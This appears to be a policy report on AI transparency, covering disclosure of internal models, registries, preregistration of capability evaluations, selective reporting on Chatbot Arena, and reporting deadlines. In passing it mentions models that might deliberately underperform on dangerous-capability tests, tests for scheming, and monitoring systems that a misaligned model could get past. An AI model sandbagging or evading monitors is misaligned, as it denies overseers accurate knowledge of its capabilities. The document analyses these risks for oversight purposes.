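### What developers disclose voluntarily

Companies published safety frameworks before any state required them, and some of those voluntary promises now have legal force. A large developer in California can now be penalized for breaking its own framework, and the same will be true in New York from January. This is the closest match in AI law to a registered trial plan, because the company writes the commitment and the state can enforce it. A developer may revise its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A vague framework is much harder to violate than a precise one, as is also true of trial plans.

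Developers have also published facts about internal models that no law required them to disclose. Anthropic said its staff used Mythos Preview widely later in its development. OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models, and it has described how it watches internal agents for misbehaviour. Anthropic has also given METR internal documents for a review of its report on sabotage risk. It let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking some of its monitoring and security systems, and the researcher found several new weaknesses.

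These examples make it harder to argue that disclosing anything about internal models would do serious commercial harm. They are less useful as a record of capabilities, because each company chose which model to describe, what to say about it and when. A developer that publishes a detailed account of one internal model may have another that it hasn't mentioned.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

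Three kinds of proposal would require developers to disclose more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, April 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is mainly about how companies should govern internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, from April 2026, lists questions for developers to answer. Proposals for national model registries, such as *AI Model Registries* (McKernon and colleagues, 2024), start from a government list of frontier models.

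| Item | Apollo Research's primer | The April 2026 paper | National model registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of models | Selected information for government | How internal models relate to released ones | An entry for each model |
| Capabilities | Tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals | Scores on AI research benchmarks and differences from released models | Possibly evaluation results |
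| Computing | Not a focus | Share of internal use that goes to internal models | Amount used in training |
| Use and access | Rules on who may use a model and why | Tasks, autonomy, human review and number of staff with access | Not a focus |
| Safeguards | Controls on the model and emergency plans | Monitoring, stress tests and planned responses | Not a focus |
| Oversight | A company team and an oversight board | Public summary, with details for regulators or trusted evaluators | A government agency |

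The April 2026 paper is the most specific about reporting. It proposes an update whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. It also discusses tying updates to the safety case, the company's written argument that a model is safe to use. A big jump in capability would require a full report, but after a quarter with little change, a short confirmation that the old argument still holds might be enough. This would save work, though it again depends on developers noticing and admitting that something has changed.

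One of the paper's four priority questions is how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones. Honest quarterly answers would reveal more about the visibility gap than anything developers must report now. The other three questions are which worrying behaviours a company monitors, what safeguards it uses and how many changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

The paper also discusses asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each has been running, but gives both lower priority. That ranking is reasonable for judging whether a model is safe, but for correcting capability trends, the count and the start dates are the most valuable items on the list. Without them, outsiders can't estimate release lags or tell whether a quarterly report has left out a model.

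A registry would supply the count, but the proposals are weak on enforcement. McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models. This resembles the medical journals' rule, but it would have little effect on internal models, which no third party uses.

Kwon and Casper list a sanction that might work better. It would bar a company from releasing products until it has shown that its internal models comply. Most developers need revenue from new releases, so they would have a strong reason to register everything. A regulator would still have to find out about a hidden model before it could block a release. Kwon and Casper also suggest rewards for disclosure, such as legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith, but they expect the companies taking the greatest risks not to sign up.

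They also describe two ways to decide which internal models a rule should cover. One is based on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the right models but is hard for a regulator to verify. The other uses a simple measure, such as the total computing a model has used since training. A regulator could check that more easily, but it might cover a harmless model that staff use constantly and miss a dangerous one they seldom run.

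### Objections to more disclosure

Developers worry most that disclosure will help competitors. Disclosing an internal model could reveal a large training run months before release, and figures on computing could expose a company's research strategy. A rival that learned a company had moved much of its computing to internal research might hurry to do the same. The April 2026 paper suggests that developers could give regulators the details first and publish them later, or publish only rounded figures. That would probably solve most of the problem, but medicine is only a partial precedent. A drug can sell for many years after its trials, whereas rivals can match a new AI model within months, so a few months' warning helps AI competitors much more.

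Security is a good reason to keep some details secret. A full description of a monitoring system could help a thief or a misaligned model get past it. This is a reason to withhold how safeguards work, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model's start date or its score on a public benchmark.

Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The April 2026 paper cites METR's concern that a developer may examine its own practices less closely if it has to publish what it finds. The existing laws create some of this risk, since a company that does fewer assessments has fewer to summarise. Requiring a fixed set of tests would reduce the risk, because a missing result would be visible.

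Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the cost. The April 2026 paper predicts that most of the work will come at the start, when a company compiles an inventory of its internal models, but it doesn't analyse staff time or expense. A short entry per model should be cheap for companies that already write system cards and quarterly summaries, but running hard benchmarks on every internal version would be expensive.

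Critics of regulation object more broadly that fixed rules will soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, a duty to list models would be easier to defend than a law naming particular benchmarks, which models might master within a year. The California State Assembly recorded that industry groups including TechNet nevertheless opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, though the committee noted that some groups might not yet have reacted to the latest changes.

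Companies can also fairly complain that state rules differ. A single incident could trigger a 15-day reporting deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if such a rule exists. The state laws are otherwise so similar that the extra burden is probably modest so far.

Others think the laws require too little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends California's approach of trusting companies to manage risks while the state checks their claims, because regulators need evidence before they can write good rules. But it says the state must improve its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent checks and on auditors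 based inside companies, an idea METR has also promoted.

### Which parts of a trial regime already exist

| Part of the regime | Clinical trials in the US | AI law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A named party responsible for reporting | Yes | Yes, with a public list of developers in New York from 2027 |
| A public list of what exists | Each covered trial | Some large models in the EU; no complete list of internal models |
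| An entry before or near the start | Within 21 days of the first patient | No equivalent for evaluations |
| A main outcome fixed in advance | Yes | No |
| Results by a deadline, whatever they show | 12 months after the last main measurement | Summaries at release; confidential summaries for internal use |
| A public record of changes | Yes | For safety frameworks only |
| Permission to delay or withhold | Certificates of delay | Redactions, with a stated reason where possible |
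| Outside checks | The FDA reviews trials of new drugs | Audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Fines for missing reports | Yes, though the FDA had imposed none by July 2026 | Yes |

The EU entry in the second row refers to Article 52 of the AI Act, the closest thing current law has to a model register. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. In principle, a company could therefore have to report a model before finishing it. But the Act defines a model's provider as a company that places it on the market, so the duty may not apply to a model that its developer never intends to sell.

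The laws identify the companies and allow penalties for false statements, but nobody outside a company can count its internal models or see which tests it planned. New York might be able to change this without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the state office adopt rules to carry out the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Requiring a dated list of each company's frontier models, including unreleased ones, would arguably fit that description, though developers could challenge the rule in court.

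## Registering frontier evaluations before they are run

A developer can mislead people about a model without falsifying any tests, by running many and publishing only the ones that came out well. Trial registers make this harder in medicine. In AI, the best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that the industry and the press followed closely.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

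Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and a model rated 50 points above another wins about 57% of the votes between them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers entered several unreleased variants at once under aliases and saw how each one scored, without having to publish most of the results.

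Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta in a sample of contests from January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, so they also ran an experiment with Cohere's models. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

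LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine variants for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also said it publishes scores only for models the public can use, which prevents a developer from simply reporting its highest score.

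That last rule works only if the developer releases the model it tested. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a statement from the site about a Meta entry that turned out to be a version customised to please human voters. Meta had released a different version to the public. The site then added the public version and said that Meta should have been clearer. Willison was also disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the problem of unpublished scores, which would have shown outsiders how well each company was doing at building models.

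Developers can choose among benchmarks as well as variants. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, points out that the largest developers say very little in recent system cards about why they include particular benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out.

### How far the best of many overstates

Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a model, all equally good, and each would score 60% on a benchmark in the long run. With about 600 questions, luck gives each score a standard error of 2 points. The highest of N such scores is expected to be

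60 + 2 × m(N)

where m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws m is 1.87, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 63.7%, which is 3.7 points too high.

| Variants tested | Expected overstatement in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Most of the overstatement comes from the first few variants, so limiting each developer to ten would do little to reduce it. The calculation assumes that the random errors in the variants' scores are independent. Similar models that answer the same questions tend to have correlated errors, and if the correlation were 0.5, the overstatement for 20 variants would fall to about 2.6 points.

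Singh and colleagues and the operators of Chatbot Arena disagree about how many points a developer gains by choosing the best of several variants, partly because they measure different things. Singh and colleagues simulated a choice among 20 variants and found a gain of about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points for only ten. A gain of 50 from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that Singh and colleagues simply chose this spread, and that it mixes luck with real differences between models. When the operators simulated identical models using real votes, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

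The operators are right that luck has a small effect on their site, and it shrinks as new votes come in. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 old votes still counted, those new votes would cut an 11-point error to about 7 points, or roughly one extra win in a hundred contests. The gap between the scores of Cohere's two identical copies was also within the normal margin of error.

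Real differences between variants are harder to dismiss. The operators say a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best model, and a variant that voters prefer does deserve its higher score. But a developer who tests 27 variants can find one that happens to suit this test and is no better at anything else. Readers would interpret its score differently if they knew the developer had tested 26 others.

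The error also persists on an ordinary benchmark with fixed questions. A lucky score stays on the record until somebody repeats the test, and outsiders can't repeat it on an internal model.

Registration removes this error if the developer names the variant that counts before seeing any scores. The developer could also test all 20 variants and publish every result, so that readers can correct the error themselves.

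### Low scores on dangerous capabilities

A developer may prefer a low score on a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, because a high score can oblige it to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Picking the lowest score from 20 equally good variants would make the model look 3.7 points too weak, but a developer can get a much lower score by putting little effort into getting the model to perform well.

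If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it scores 30% on a test that allows one attempt per task. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A criminal with a stolen model can try as often as they like, so the higher figure may be closer to the real risk. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that safety claims depend on the assumption that testers have drawn out a model's full abilities, and that developers should have to state and defend this assumption. They doubt anyone can yet justify it for models acting on their own, which might deliberately do badly on a test.

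A registered plan for testing a dangerous capability has to set a minimum amount of effort, because registering a weak test in advance does not make it stronger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, recommends checking whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability or the model refusing to answer. A plan can require this check, for example by specifying that the test use a version of the model without safety training.

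### What to register

A drug trial is a natural unit to register because it has one plan, one group of patients and one set of results. AI development has several possible equivalents.

| Unit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Outsiders learn of a model before it exists | One run can produce many models, and early notice helps rivals |
| Model | Outsiders can count a company's models | A model can improve greatly without a new name |
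| Checkpoint (a saved version of a model) | Identifies exactly what the developer tested | A run produces many, and staff use few of them |
| Evaluation | Closest to a trial, with a plan and a result | Reveals nothing about models with no registered evaluation |

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry that would group models into families. To save work, developers would keep details only for the most capable model in each important respect. This suits a government that wants to know what the strongest models can do, but it wouldn't help with selective reporting, because a developer with 27 variants would need to record only those that performed best.

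Registering both models and evaluations works better. Each model gets a short entry with a permanent number, and each planned evaluation gets its own entry under that number. Before the evaluation starts, the developer files a fingerprint of the checkpoint, which is a short code that a standard program calculates from the model's files. Changing even one file changes the code. Outsiders could then count the models and evaluations, and an auditor with access to the files could confirm which version was tested.

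A benchmark's design can also be registered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting evaluations, covers whether the designers publicly committed, before building the test, to what they would measure and how they would choose tasks. This matters most when a developer writes its own benchmark, because the developer could otherwise drop the tasks on which its model does badly.

### What should trigger registration

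Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. California's threshold of 10^26 operations could serve as the trigger. But models can improve a lot after training through changes that use little computing power, such as better tools, and a small model that learns from a large one may be very capable while staying below the threshold.

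Tying registration to internal deployment would come closer to giving the public the information it needs. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public deployment, which for a model like Claude Mythos Preview would come weeks after staff had started using it. A rule could instead require registration before a model is available to, say, 50 employees, or before any version of it can change the company's code without approval. The second condition matters because a model can do important work for very few people. Companies could still delay registration by keeping a model within a small team, so the rule also needs a deadline, such as 60 days after training ends.

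A capability threshold would limit the burden to the models that matter most, but a developer can't know whether a model has crossed it without testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests testing in stages. AISI starts with automated tests that take a few days. A surprising result leads to one or two weeks of more careful work, and a large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of expert testing. Capability therefore works better as a trigger for further tests than as a trigger for the first registry entry.

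A large training run requires the developer to open an entry for the model. Once the developer plans for staff to use the model, it must run a basic set of tests, and more tests if the model scores high on those. To keep up with later changes, the developer could repeat the basic tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests this schedule for reporting benchmark scores.

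### What an entry has to fix

An entry should fix every choice that could change the score, so that the developer cannot make these choices after seeing it. Such choices may explain much of the gap between the FrontierMath scores that OpenAI and Epoch AI reported for o3.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives a more systematic example. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, in 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, questions and treatment of outliers. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

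The registry entry has to name the tasks, tools, token budget (how much text the model may read and write) and number of attempts. It also has to say how the attempts combine into a score, since "five attempts" could mean the average or the best. It has to state the primary outcome, the result that would change the developer's behaviour, and the statistical method. Finally, it has to set rules for failed runs, because a developer that can decide afterwards whether refusals and crashes count as failures can move the score either way.

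Evaluators can't fix every detail in advance. AISI writes and approves its experiments, and even a draft of its report, before it gets access to a model. It leaves out the final prompts and settings because testers need to learn how to get the best performance from each new model. Instead, it registers the method for finding them, and has testers tune on separate tasks so that they can't fit their prompts to the questions in the final test.

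### An invented entry

The company, model and numbers below are invented. The test measures whether a model can do AI research tasks that take a human expert about a day.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and filing time | E-0142, filed 3 May 2027, 10:15 UTC |
| Developer and model | Northfield AI, model M-0031, registered at the start of training on 11 January 2027 |
| Version to be tested | The version staff are using at 09:00 UTC on 10 May; fingerprint filed before the first run |
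| Who runs the test | Northfield's evaluation team; an outside evaluator holds the tasks and receives a copy of every log |
| Tasks | All 120 tasks in Research Day 2.1; fingerprint public, contents private |
| Tools | A Linux computer with one GPU and no internet access; agent software version 5.2 |
| Token budget | 2 million per attempt |
| Attempts | Five per task, all of which count |
| Tuning | At least ten staff-days, using only 40 separate practice tasks; final prompts filed before the main test |
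| Refusals | Testers use a version trained without refusals; any that remain count as failures, and the report lists them |
| Crashes and cheating | One rerun after a crash; if more than 5% of attempts still crash, the whole test is repeated. Two reviewers check successes, and cheating counts as failure |
| Primary outcome | Average success rate across the 120 tasks |
| Analysis | 95% confidence interval, found by repeatedly resampling the tasks |
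| Threshold | If the upper end of the interval is 50% or higher, Northfield treats the model as having the capability and starts fuller tests within 14 days |
| Secondary outcomes | Share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts; success rate on 30 named tasks with 10 million tokens |
| Earlier testing | Three earlier versions scored 29%, 33% and 38% on the practice tasks; none has attempted the main tasks |
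| Planned dates | 10 to 24 May 2027 |

Now suppose Northfield publishes a system card in August. The card reports a score of 44% on 112 tasks, with a confidence interval from 37% to 51%, and describes this as below the company's 50% threshold. Without the entry, most readers would accept that description.

A reader who has the entry can see that the threshold applies to the upper end of the interval, which is 51%. By its own rule, Northfield should have treated the model as having the capability and started fuller tests. The reader can also see that eight tasks are missing. Even if the model had succeeded on every attempt at those eight, its average would have been 47.7%, so leaving them out can't have hidden an average above 50%. Northfield should still explain why it left them out.

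The entry also listed two secondary outcomes, so readers can ask for them if they aren't in the system card. The results from the 30 tasks with a larger token budget are especially useful, since a big improvement there would suggest that 2 million tokens was too few to show what the model can do.

Some checks need more than the public entry. Only someone with the model's files can compare the fingerprints, and only the outside evaluator can confirm that the logs contain 600 attempts. No document can prove that Northfield's staff tried their best during the ten days of tuning, although the evaluator could repeat part of that work.

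### Evaluations that researchers have preregistered

Researchers preregistered several tests of AI models in 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass marks and grading programs before it collected any data on three models. After each answer, its software checked that the provider had used the exact version named in the plan, and stopped if it had not. This simple check protects against a provider quietly replacing a model halfway through a test.

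Advance criteria also led some researchers to publish clear failures. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) set 27 criteria and required each to pass in four separate analyses. Of the resulting 108 checks, 89 failed, and the paper reported that its hypothesis was not supported. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) stated in advance what it would claim after each possible result, including failure. That practice is worth copying in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because a company could otherwise find a reassuring interpretation for any score.

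Other entries show that registration can go wrong even when researchers are open about the problems. The plan for *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) called for 960 runs, but the researchers uploaded an old draft that called for 1,440. The registry doesn't allow changes, so the wrong plan stays permanently on record with a correction beside it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) was registered after its researchers had seen one model's scores on two benchmarks, a fact they disclosed in the entry.

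*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing what its researchers planned with what they did. They planned a detailed evaluation of every response but completed one for only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run. They also skipped a planned check on the evaluation method and replaced one statistical test with a description. A careful reader of the registration could have found these changes, but the table saves hours of work. A register could require one with every result.

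Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, went furthest by registering a test for a model that didn't exist yet. They wanted to stop researchers from adjusting the prompt when they use a language model to analyse data until they get the answer they want. In one of the study's two tasks, models judged whether peer reviews written in 2020 were by AI. Thomas and colleagues assumed that none were, so if a model labelled a substantial share as AI-written, that was a false finding. In the other task, models judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories, and the correct answers were split about evenly between the first day and the second.

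On 25 March 2026, Thomas and colleagues registered 11 combinations of prompts and settings, along with a rule for which future models would count. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of those did not on Grok 4.20. Across 20 models, about 73% of false findings disappeared on the next model released.

None of these studies involved a frontier developer registering a test of its own unreleased model. AISI comes closest because it prepares internal plans for tests before release, but it describes them mainly as a way to ensure quality under time pressure. Carro and colleagues' protocol puts registration after the planning stage and allows it to be private. They say the protocol isn't suited to very short timelines or routine evaluations, and is unlikely to cover everything a large lab does for a frontier model.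 Tests before release are often rushed and routine, so developers would need to have their plans ready long before the model is ready.

### Models that change every week

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may update a model several times during a test. If every version needed a new plan, staff would spend much of their time on forms.

A standing protocol would avoid most of this work. The developer would register a test once, with a rule for which future versions must take it, and then file only a fingerprint and a date for each version. Thomas and colleagues show that such a rule can work for a model nobody has seen. They advise making the rule precise enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies, and stating in advance what happens when a company starts a new model family. For internal models, the rule would need a criterion other than release,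 such as the number of staff with access.

Under a standing protocol, a developer knows which test is coming and can train its next model for it. Thomas and colleagues didn't face this problem because their researchers had no influence over the next model. The test will also become too easy. A register could replace the protocol on a fixed schedule and require one model to take both the old and new tests, so that scores stay comparable over time. Even then, each score describes only one version of a model, and the version staff use a month later may be more capable.

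### Tests that are cheap to repeat

Because some evaluations are cheap to run, an AI developer could secretly run one 20 times and then register the twenty-first run, which no drug company could do with a large trial. Running all the models for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, for example, cost less than $5.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that when an experiment is so cheap to run, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because low cost makes it easier to search for a result and hide the search. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to declare how many prompts and models they have already tried. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final test but doesn't show the earlier attempts.

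Vaccaro's argument is stronger, but a declaration depends on the developer's honesty. An outside evaluator that holds the tasks can limit and count the attempts. This fails if the developer can write similar tasks and practise on them, although the practice would at least have to produce a skill that carries over to new tasks.

The most important frontier tests are harder to repeat than these arguments suggest. METR's evaluations take long enough that a developer would find it hard to repeat one dozens of times without anyone noticing. Tests that are easy to run also offer an advantage that medicine lacks, because a plan can include many combinations of prompts and settings and require the developer to report the results of all of them, which is more informative than any single score.

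### Useful tests that nobody planned

Testers often learn what to look for by using a model. A strict rule against unplanned tests would make them ignore a worrying ability because they hadn't planned a test for it.

Vaccaro would allow any test, as long as researchers label the unplanned ones as exploratory and confirm important findings in a new registered test. Plans can also contain branches. For example, if the model solves more than 90% of the pilot tasks, the testers switch to a harder set chosen in advance. If they need to change the plan, they file an amendment before collecting the data it covers.

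Labeling a result exploratory should weaken evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it is dangerous. A model that breaks into a secure computer during an unplanned test has shown that it can. Failing an unplanned test is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the testers may have tried several tests and reported only the one it failed. A register should therefore let developers use exploratory results to warn that a model is dangerous, but not to claim that it is safe.

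Companies could still abuse the "exploratory" label by applying it to every test. To prevent this, the register could require at least one planned primary outcome for each area of serious risk. That requirement wouldn't cover a risk nobody had thought of when the company wrote its plan, which is one reason to review the list of required areas regularly.

### Plans that leak into training

Publishing an AI benchmark's questions can raise scores, because the questions may end up in a model's training data, whereas publishing a drug trial's plan doesn't make the drug work better. Singh and colleagues tested a related effect by training models with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions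 and no human voters, so the result doesn't show the same gain on the leaderboard itself. It does show that training on similar questions can raise scores on a fixed test.

A developer could keep the details of its plan private by filing a sealed entry, which contains only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full text. The register would record when the hash was filed. When the developer later reveals the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. The developer should add a long random string to the plan before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could guess likely plans until one matched.

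The time stamp has to come from someone other than the researchers. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second its researchers froze their plan, but the record is in their own private repository, and they acknowledge that no independent party confirmed the time. The type of fingerprint matters too. *Located but Not Releasable* used MD5, an old method that lets people create two different files with the same fingerprint, so a dishonest researcher could prepare two plans and reveal the more convenient one.

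A secure seal doesn't stop a developer from filing 20 different plans and opening only the one that fits its results, so the register would have to publish the number of sealed entries and require developers to open all of them eventually. Outsiders can't object to a vague plan while it is sealed, so the register's staff or an outside evaluator should read each plan when it is filed. The primary outcome, threshold and number of tasks can usually be public from the start, since publishing them doesn't give away the answers.

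Sealing keeps the plan secret, but evaluators still have to give the model the tasks. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. AISI asks companies to guarantee that they won't. Evaluators can also avoid reusing tasks, but tasks that take an expert a day to complete are expensive to write.

### Who could insist on registration

No journal controls what AI developers publish. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funders to require preregistration, and this could work for academic studies. It would have little effect on a company that doesn't need a grant or a conference paper.

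Organisations that own private tests have more power, because a developer needs their cooperation to get a score. An owner could refuse to run the test without a registry entry, or insist on publishing the score of every variant. Singh and colleagues ask Chatbot Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Owners may hesitate to be strict with companies that pay them or supply models, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. A strict owner could also lose developers to a more lenient competitor.

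Capability trackers could refuse to include unregistered scores that developers report themselves. Epoch AI still uses such scores for some benchmarks, so it would lose data at first under this rule. Large customers could ask for registered results before signing a contract, much as they already ask for security audits.

All of these methods work only if a developer wants credit for a score. They would help with the models companies advertise, including some that aren't yet on sale. A company that plans to keep a model for its own staff has nothing to gain from a leaderboard, so only a law, or a condition attached to something else the company needs, could make it register evaluations of that model.

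## Reporting results: deadlines, delays and redactions

A registered evaluation needs a deadline for reporting its results. Clinical trial rules allow 12 months, which is tolerable because a drug is the same substance a year later, but an AI company may have replaced its best model several times by then.

Time horizons that double every d months grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the T months before a result comes out. The table shows this growth factor for the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months and for METR's original estimate of seven months. It also shows how many points the ECI would gain over the same period at 14 points a year.

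| Time until publication | Horizon growth, doubling every 3.5 months | Horizon growth, doubling every 7 months | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 14 |
| 6 months | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 7 |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.5 |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2 |

Under medicine's deadline, by the time the public saw a result, the best models would be able to handle tasks about eleven times as long. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, describes the same problem with an annual review.

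Very short deadlines would add little because the scores are uncertain. METR's choice of curve can change a time horizon by about as much as two months of progress, and the three-point margin of error on a leading ECI score equals about 2.6 months of progress. A deadline of two or three months would therefore keep the error from delay to about the size of the measurement error.

A deadline of much less than a month would also be hard to meet. METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation, and Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report 30 days after the report's cutoff date of 15 July.

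Late results are still useful for studying the past, because a tracker can plot a year-old score at its correct date and so correct the slope of the trend. But they come too late to warn anyone about the model.

### When the clock should start

Counting the reporting deadline from the end of training gives the earliest warning, but training has no clear end. Developers keep fine-tuning a model after pretraining, sometimes while staff are already using it, so a company could postpone its deadline by calling the model unfinished.

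First internal use is easier to check, because a company can log who has access to a model. The rule still has to define first use, since a few researchers may try a model weeks before everyone else. METR's study of Anthropic used the day most staff got access. That date works well for a trend line, but the countdown to a reporting deadline should start sooner.

The third option is for every company to report, on a fixed date each quarter, the score of the best model its staff can use, whether or not the company plans to release that model. METR has moved in this direction. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of companies instead of tests tied to launches, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was the pilot.

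The next table applies two of these reporting deadlines to models with known dates. The first is 90 days after the earliest known internal use. The second is 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | Developer published results | Due under the 90-day clock | Due under the quarterly clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About December 2022 | 30 October 2022 |
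| o3 | By 20 December 2024 | 20 December 2024, selected scores | By 20 March 2025 | By 30 January 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 30 April 2026 |

The public would have learned about GPT-4 months earlier under either deadline. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview sooner than both deadlines required, so neither would have changed anything.

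Quarterly reporting does better than the 90-day deadline for these three models, partly by luck. A model that staff first used on 1 April wouldn't appear in a report until 30 July, four months later, by which time horizons would have grown 2.2-fold, but the average wait would be two and a half months. Quarterly reports also reveal less to rivals, because they come out on the same dates whether or not the company has a new model, and they let outsiders compare companies at the same point in time.

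Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, such as February's *Risk Report* (2026), and a system card with each release. If risk reports are six months apart and take a month to prepare, the public could wait seven months to hear about an internal model, long enough for the time horizon to double twice. Quarterly reports would be better, with an extra one whenever a new internal model beats the last reported score by a large margin, such as five ECI points.

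### What rivals and attackers could learn

Many companies would object to any of these deadlines. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued more bluntly that the details METR wanted to publish could show other labs how to go faster.

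This objection is strong for training methods. A rival that learned exactly how Anthropic had improved its training could copy the method within weeks, and Anthropic has no patent to stop it. The objection is much weaker for a score, which shows rivals that a better model is possible but not how to build it.

Learning that a capability is possible might still lead a rival to fund research it would otherwise have dropped, or to cut its safety testing short to catch up. But companies that can't see each other's results may assume they are behind and rush anyway. There's little evidence on which reaction is more common, so the risk of a race is a reason to publish less detail, but not a good reason to publish nothing.

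Sponsors of clinical trials can protect commercial secrets by delaying some information and redacting other parts. A sponsor that files a certificate of delay can postpone results for up to two years from the filing date. If it files just before the normal deadline, it can therefore wait almost three years from the end of the main measurements. In AI, the time horizon would double about ten times in that period. Under the Final Rule, sponsors must also post the trial's protocol and statistical plan with the results, but they may first remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They can't redact anything that the register requires elsewhere, such as the primary outcome.

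Drug companies learn from each other's trials. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), the economist Joshua Krieger studied how they react when a competitor abandons a drug. If the two companies' drugs were for the same market and used similar technology, the news more than doubled the chance that the second company would drop its own project. Krieger concluded that this was mainly because the company learned something about the science from its rival's failure. Otherwise, it might have seen the rival's exit as an opportunity and continued.

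That is good for patients and investors, since fewer companies spend money on a drug that won't work. The first company loses an advantage only because its rival stops wasting money. The study measured reactions to abandoned projects rather than to results on a public register, so it doesn't show how much a successful result helps competitors. In AI, the same kind of learning would save computing power by keeping developers from repeating failed ideas. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might see that as a drawback.

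Attackers and competitors need different information. A high score on a hacking test shows attackers which model is worth stealing, though they would probably guess it was the newest one. Details of a company's safeguards would help them far more. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and asks companies to disclose their policies for unreleased models without sharing everything about the models.

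### Different information for different readers

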